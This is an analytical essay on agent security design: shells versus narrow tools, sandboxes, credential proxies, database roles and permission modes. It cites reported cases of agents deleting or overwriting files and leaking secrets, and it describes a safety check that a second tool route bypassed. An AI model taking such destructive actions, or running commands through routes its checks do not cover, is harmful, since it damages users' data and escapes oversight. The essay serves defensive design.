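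They propose to recover most of these advantages outside the agent. The agent would run in a container that can connect only to the business platform. A *proxy*, a program that relays the agent's requests, would hold the credential and add it to each request, so the agent would never see the credential. The company could also log requests and refuse unwanted ones in one place.

The researchers say they argued for this design but didn't evaluate it. They ran no attacks on their agents, whose login details were in environment variables that the shell could read. Their experiments show that shell agents complete more work, but not that this design would make them safe.

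A proxy that checks requests also resembles a tool catalogue. If it only lets the agent create orders and support tickets, somebody has to write and maintain that list, and tasks outside it will fail. The proxy may still cause fewer tasks to fail than ServiceNow's catalogue did, because a rule that permits creating tickets can allow every field. The developer would then add checks only for the fields that could do harm.

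Anthropic already uses a proxy of this kind in the web version of Claude Code. The agent can run any command in Git, the program that records versions of code, but its sandbox doesn't contain the user's real GitHub token. When the agent tries to upload code, the proxy adds the token only after making checks, such as whether the code is going to the branch the user configured. This restricts the one operation that affects the shared project while letting the agent keep its shell.

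### Production data that the agent has to change

A sandbox offers the least protection when the agent's job is to change a production database. It can protect the machine where the agent runs its commands, but it has to let the agent's changes through to the database, and mistaken changes reach it the same way correct ones do.

Database permissions can prevent an agent from destroying data while letting it keep its shell. Anthropic's engineers write that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to production. An administrator creates a *role*, a named set of permissions, that allows only `SELECT`, the SQL statement for reading. The database then rejects every `UPDATE` or `DELETE`, whether the agent sends it with `psql` or from a program it wrote. The main remaining risk is that the agent leaks data, so the network limits matter as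 much as before.

However, a read-only agent can't archive customer 4182, and write permissions are less precise than the task requires. Suppose the administrator also allows the role to change the `status` column of the `customers` table. The agent can't delete customers or change their names, but it can archive all 10,000 in one statement because the permission covers the whole column.

To limit the agent to one customer per call, a developer can store a function in the database and let the role run that function but not change the table directly. From the shell, the agent would then write:

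`psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "SELECT archive_customer(4182)"`

The function is also a narrow tool, but it sits in the database instead of in the agent's list of tools. The developer has to write the same checks for it, and a cap matters more because an agent with a shell can call the function for every customer in one short loop.

The arrangement has an advantage over a catalogue that contains only `archive_customer`, because the agent can also search. It can query for all the inactive customers and then archive them one at a time. It can read widely but write only in ways the developer has approved. ServiceNow's and Microsoft's experiments didn't include this combination, so nobody knows how much of the shell's lead it would keep. It seems promising for office work, where many tasks involve a lot of searching and one small change.

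Some platforms don't allow such precise permissions. PocketOS's founder complained that his hosting company's tokens couldn't be limited this way. When a platform can't restrict operations, the company using the agent has to restrict them in a proxy or a narrow tool.

### Folders that allow writing but not deleting

Anthropic applied a similar idea to files. In the May design, a folder shared with Cowork could allow reading only, reading and writing, or reading and writing without deleting. The no-delete mode limits what an agent can do as well as where it can do it. The agent can use any program to edit a report or add a new one, but it can't delete the old one.

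Links to other folders, like the junctions in the Windows accident, could bypass such a limit. Anthropic's engineers warn that the software must find where a link leads before checking whether the agent may access that folder.

A no-delete mode prevents only some of the harm, because an agent can also destroy a file's contents by overwriting it. Zhong and colleagues classified the public reports that involved actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Agents had overwritten or corrupted files in 44% of them, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. A sandbox around the project folder would not have prevented many of these cases either, since only 42% involved harm outside the project.

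Keeping old versions protects against both deletion and overwriting. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about 99% of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and needed less input from the user. The user still has to review the changes attentively, but a list of changed files is easier to judge than a series of commands.

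Rollback can undo changes only within the environment that keeps the old versions. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes this limit in its own system, where restoring a container can't reverse effects that have already left it. For example, it can't unsend an email or restore a customer record changed on another company's server.

### Matching the limit to the asset

The best limit depends mainly on whether the agent can work on a copy and whether somebody can undo its mistakes.

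| What needs protection | Limit that suits it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code, spreadsheets and test data | A sandbox with a copy, and a review before the results replace the original | The reviewer accepts bad work |
| Original files that the agent only consults | A read-only folder | The agent leaks their contents |
| Original files that the agent edits | Saved versions, with a no-delete mode as a cheaper partial measure | Nobody notices the damage in time |
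| Passwords and tokens | Storage outside the sandbox, with a proxy that adds them to approved requests | The agent misuses an approved request |
| Confidential records that the agent reads | A read-only role for the necessary tables, and a closed network | The agent misreads the data |
| Production records that the agent changes | Narrow operations with a cap, in a tool, a proxy or the database | The agent changes the wrong record |
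| Payments and messages to outsiders | Narrow operations with a cap, and approval by a person for large or unusual cases | A small mistake goes through and can't be undone |

For the first three rows, a company would gain little from replacing the shell with narrow tools, and its agents could complete much less work. For the last two, the agent's job requires affecting something outside the sandbox, so isolation can't replace a limit on the operation itself.

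Many agents need both a shell and narrow tools. A support agent might analyse a spreadsheet of complaints and then archive three accounts. Its shell can run in a sandbox that has no route to the customer database and no credential for it, while `archive_customer` runs on a separate server. The agent can then use the shell freely on the spreadsheet but can change an account only through `archive_customer`.

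## Why developers keep choosing the shell: what they say and what their incentives suggest

Most developers of coding agents give the model a shell, usually alongside a few structured tools. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that ten let the model run commands. Of those ten, mini-SWE-agent is the only one that offers just the shell, while the rest also have tools for jobs such as reading or editing files. In the three agents without a command tool, the user or ordinary software decides most of what happens next, so the model needs less freedom.

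Some developers now want to drop the structured tools too. The experiments support some of their reasons much better than others.

### Models know the shell from training

In *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash*, Schmid (2026) describes rebuilding a coding agent with only two tools, bash and an image viewer. A few months earlier, he had advised developers against using shell commands to read or edit files, because a careless command could flood the model with output and a quoting mistake could corrupt an edit. He changed his mind because models had become much better at writing small command-line programs, an improvement he attributes to patterns they learned from public source code.

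Schmid also ran the same coding tasks with separate tools for reading, writing, editing and searching. He reports that the agent with bash did as well or better, but he gives no scores, so readers can't judge how large the difference was or whether it was due to chance.

Other experiments partly support his explanation. Fan and colleagues found that their largest Nemotron model did well with bash alone, but Mistral Medium 3.5 fixed far fewer bugs without its other tools. Bechard and colleagues tested shell agents on business software with and without the platforms' official documentation, which made almost no difference overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 72.7% of tasks without it and 71.8% with it, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 78.7% without it and 79.2% with it. The clearest gain was Sonnet's 4.7 points on ERPNext, the least common of the three platforms. These results fit the idea that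 models already know popular systems well, but an agent with a generic API tool can use that knowledge too.

Training also matters less when a tool is small and well described. Zechner (2025) wrote terminalcp, a program that lets an agent operate interactive software such as a debugger. *MCP vs CLI* compares it with tmux and screen, two established programs that would have appeared in Claude's training data. Claude Code attempted three tasks ten times with each of four interfaces: tmux, screen, and terminalcp through either MCP or the command line.

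Both versions of terminalcp succeeded in every run, while screen failed every run of one task. Each terminalcp version's runs cost about $19 to $20 in total, compared with $22 for tmux. A page of instructions was apparently enough to make up for the new tool not being in the training data. The test is small and the model is now old, but newer models probably follow such instructions at least as well.

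Zechner compared two ways for an agent to call terminalcp, and both let the agent start any command. His result therefore doesn't show that narrow tools match a shell.

### One command can combine many steps

In one of Schmid's examples, an agent renames a variable across four files with a single program. The program first counts how often each piece of old text appears and stops if any count is wrong. It then changes the files, checks the code, runs the tests and prints a summary. With a tool that replaces one piece of text at a time, the agent would need at least five calls before running any tests.

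*Do We Even Need Multiple Tools?* (2026) reports a similar effect from replacing three file tools with bash in a small homemade agent. The original agent took 13 steps to read and describe a project, while the bash version took three to give an overview. The two requests were worded differently, so this is a demonstration rather than a fair test. Bash also returned many hidden files that were no use to the model, which a narrow listing tool could have left out. The agent's developer reached no firm verdict.

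Controlled experiments support the claim well, at least for capable models. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the largest model made 32% fewer calls on SWE-bench Verified with bash alone, and 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. But the benefit comes from writing programs, not from bash in particular. Xu and colleagues report that agents restricted to writing Python used 56% fewer tokens than agents with bash, at a similar success rate. The Python-only agents were also slightly less consistent over five attempts with all three models.

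A developer can get part of this benefit without allowing every command. In Microsoft's experiment, for example, programmatic tool calling cut costs but hardly improved the work.

Schmid's program is also careful only because the agent chose to count the matches first. A purpose-built renaming tool would do so every time.

### Narrow tools take work to build and update

Even a developer who recommends replacing shell commands with narrow tools concedes, in *Cover the Shell, Control the Agent*, that every set of tools is a project, with inputs to define, errors to handle and tests to write. The same feature might take an afternoon to write in bash.

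None of these studies measured how many hours upkeep takes, but there are signs that it is a real problem. Bechard and colleagues chose widely used tool servers for their experiment and found that some had configuration files listing tools with no code to run them. The gaps in ServiceNow's catalogue also suggest an upkeep problem.

A shell doesn't remove all of this work, because somebody still has to learn how each platform behaves. In another test by Bechard and colleagues, shell agents could save notes for later tasks. They wrote 38 files, mostly about pitfalls such as misleading field names and quotation marks that broke a request. On ServiceNow, the notes cut the average cost of a task from $0.78 to $0.44 and raised success by 3.4 points.

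A narrow tool would contain much of the same knowledge in its code. Having the agent write that knowledge in notes is less work for the developer, but it adds the risk that a bad note can mislead the agent in every later task that uses it. The researchers recommend treating the notes as untrusted input.

### Long tool lists take up the model's context

A model's *context* is the text it can take into account at once, and tool definitions normally take up some of it. Zechner complains that many MCP servers make agents perform worse by offering dozens of tools and returning unnecessary output. A developer of the coding agent Posit Assistant also writes, in *Help! My coding agent can run code*, that agents handle large numbers of tools badly. The developer suspects that models have seen far more examples of people writing code than of people choosing from a list of special tools.

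GitHub's experience partly supports the complaint, since its coding agent improved after the company cut most of the default tools, though GitHub made other changes at the same time. Bechard and colleagues' token counts also offer some support. On ServiceNow and GitLab, which had about 80 tools each, narrow-tool agents used more tokens than shell agents in 10 of 14 task categories. On ERPNext, which had seven tools, they used fewer in all four categories.

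The length of the lists may not be the cause, however. Agents on ServiceNow and GitLab often lacked the right tool, and they may have used extra tokens looking for workarounds. A proper test would add irrelevant tools while keeping the useful ones the same.

Even if long tool lists harm agents, a developer can shorten the list without adding a shell. Rombaut describes Prometheus, an agent that has a different set of tools for each stage of its work. The stage that edits code has five file tools, while the stage that checks a fix can only run commands. This keeps each list short, though the checking stage still has broad power.

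### Users ask for things nobody foresaw

The Posit developer argues that a coding agent shouldn't be limited to jobs its developer thought of, because it is much more useful when users can ask for anything. Schmid likewise values the shell because developers don't have to predict every useful operation. Vercel's small test of its data agent suggested the same.

The experiments strongly support the need for breadth, because agents left many tasks undone with both ready-made and purpose-built tool catalogues. But breadth doesn't always require a shell. With the generic API tool, agents could do nearly all the business software work they had otherwise left undone. The argument for a shell is much stronger in coding, where the agent has to run programs that didn't exist when the developer chose the tools.

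Benchmarks fix their tasks in advance, so how well either interface handles requests that nobody anticipated remains untested. The Posit developer also limits the claim to coding agents and writes that a restricted set of tools is the right choice for something like a customer-support agent.

### The case for replacing shell commands

*Cover the Shell, Control the Agent* uses the example of saving changes to a project with Git. An agent with a shell might write:

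`git add -A && git commit -m "fix: update handler"`

This command saves every change in whatever folder and branch the agent is in. If the agent is mistaken about either, or if the folder contains an unfinished file, the command may still succeed. Facts like these, which affect the result but don't appear in the command, are called *hidden state*. The developer's replacement is a commit tool that works out the right folder, looks for leftover debugging code and checks that this type of change belongs on the current branch. If something is wrong, the tool returns an error that explains how to fix it.

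There is good evidence that checking inputs helps, but mostly for weaker models. Xu and colleagues' structured tools prevented many small errors by the weakest model, but the stronger models made few of these errors even without them. On business software, the platform rejected a much larger share of changes from shell agents than from narrow-tool agents, but the shell agents usually recovered.

Clearer logs are a plausible benefit, as even Bechard and colleagues acknowledge, but nobody has measured it. A useful experiment would give reviewers both kinds of log and count how many harmful actions they found in each.

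The argument about hidden state is also largely untested, although it fits accidents such as the one in which an agent changed the location of the home folder and then deleted the real one. A shell tool can remove some hidden state by itself. Docker, for example, starts a new shell session for every call, so a change of folder or a temporary setting doesn't carry over to the next command, though changes to files and the current Git branch do.

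Shell access can be partial, so the developer overstates the case in saying that an agent either has bash or doesn't. The coding agent Kiro lets users list which shell commands may run without the user's approval and which may never run, according to its documentation, *Built-in tools*. Such lists are easy to get wrong, though. Kiro's example forbids `git push .*`, a pattern that requires a space after "push". Read literally, it doesn't match plain `git push`, so Kiro would ask the user about that command instead of refusing it.

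*Cover the Shell, Control the Agent* recommends replacing the shell gradually. The developer estimates that five common operations make up 80% of an agent's bash use, and suggests building tools for those and keeping bash for the rest. This is a sensible way to reduce mistakes, but an agent that still has bash can do as much damage as before.

Removing bash at that point would stop agents from finishing many tasks. If each step had an independent 80% chance of being one of the five operations, an agent could finish only 11% of ten-step tasks without bash. The real share would probably be higher, because simple steps tend to occur in the same tasks. Still, a set of narrow tools that covers most commands may cover far fewer whole tasks, which helps explain why developers keep bash as a fallback.

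### What current products allow by default

Most coding products keep the shell and add some control over when a command may run. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, either the user or a second model reviews the agent's actions in Claude Code, depending on the mode. The starting mode depends on the user's plan and settings and on where they open the session.

The table also covers several other products. The rows for Codex CLI and Gemini CLI come from Rombaut's April 2026 survey, so those products may have changed since then.

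| Product | Control over shell commands | Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The user or a second model reviews them, depending on the mode | A sandbox that the user can configure |
| Docker's agent | The user confirms each one by default | An optional sandbox |
| Kiro | The user confirms any that aren't on a permitted list | Not covered in the tool documentation |
| Posit Assistant | A model reviews commands that the sandbox blocks | A sandbox for every tool |
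| Codex CLI | A second model scores the risk of each action | A sandbox enforced by the operating system |
| Gemini CLI | Rules allow, block or require approval for each tool | None |

Docker warns that its shell tool gives agents "full access to the system shell". It recommends the sandbox for extra isolation and a limit of 20 to 50 rounds for typical coding agents. The limit stops an agent from running forever, but the agent could still delete a database in one round. Docker also offers a `--yolo` option that approves every tool call automatically.

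Some of these products encourage narrower tools without requiring them. Kiro's descriptions recommend its own search tools over the `find` and `grep` commands, but the model can still run those commands in the shell.

Controls on the shell may also fail to cover other tools that are just as powerful. In Zechner's test, Claude Code checked each bash command for signs of malicious code but didn't run this check on terminalcp when it was called through MCP. Partly for that reason, the MCP version took 51 minutes in total, compared with 66 for the command-line version. The MCP version could start the same programs without that check, so a company should check whether its safeguards cover every tool that can run a command.

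### What the incentives suggest

Developers may also favour the shell for reasons they don't mention. This is an inference from how people test and pay for agents, and none of the sources measured it.

Benchmark scores reflect the shell's benefits but mostly leave out its risks. In most of the experiments on completed work, the score covered only the requested result. A developer who removes the shell will therefore see the score fall, with no credit for limiting the damage an agent can do. Bechard and colleagues point to two exceptions, AppWorld and AutomationBench, which also check for changes that weren't part of the task.

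The test environment adds to this bias. Agents built mainly for benchmarks usually run in containers that researchers discard afterwards, so an agent that damages one does no lasting harm. But Rombaut found that Gemini CLI, Aider and OpenCode, which people use on their own projects, ran without isolation.

Ordinary use can be just as misleading. If a company gave a shell agent 400 tasks in a month-long trial, the agent would complete about 154 more than one with a ready-made tool catalogue, based on the average difference ServiceNow measured. If a shell agent caused a disaster once in 10,000 tasks, the company would have about a 4% chance of seeing one that month. Even if disasters were five times as common, the chance would be only 18%. Most companies would therefore finish the trial pleased with the shell, whether or not the risk was acceptable.

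The person who chooses the tools often doesn't have to repair the damage when an agent makes a mistake. A company that sells an agent gains customers if the agent completes more work, while the customer usually has to restore the deleted files. Safer settings also tend to require more effort. Anthropic describes sandboxing as high-maintenance because users have to configure each new capability. It says skipping permission prompts needs no maintenance but gives no protection. Since users approve nearly all prompts anyway, a busy developer has an obvious reason to turn them off.

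These incentives don't fully explain the choice. Coding agents have to run code, so many developers would choose a shell even if they paid for the damage from every accident. Sellers also lose customers when an accident becomes public, and they have worked hard on sandboxes and automatic checks. Incentives matter more for work such as updating business records, where a generic API tool can do most of the same jobs.

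One could test this explanation by comparing companies that run agents on their own records with companies that sell agents to others. If incentives matter, the first group should choose narrower tools for similar tasks. The Posit developer's view that customer-support agents should have restricted tools fits this, since a company pays for its own support agent's mistaken refunds. But support requests are more predictable than coding tasks, which could explain the developer's view equally well.
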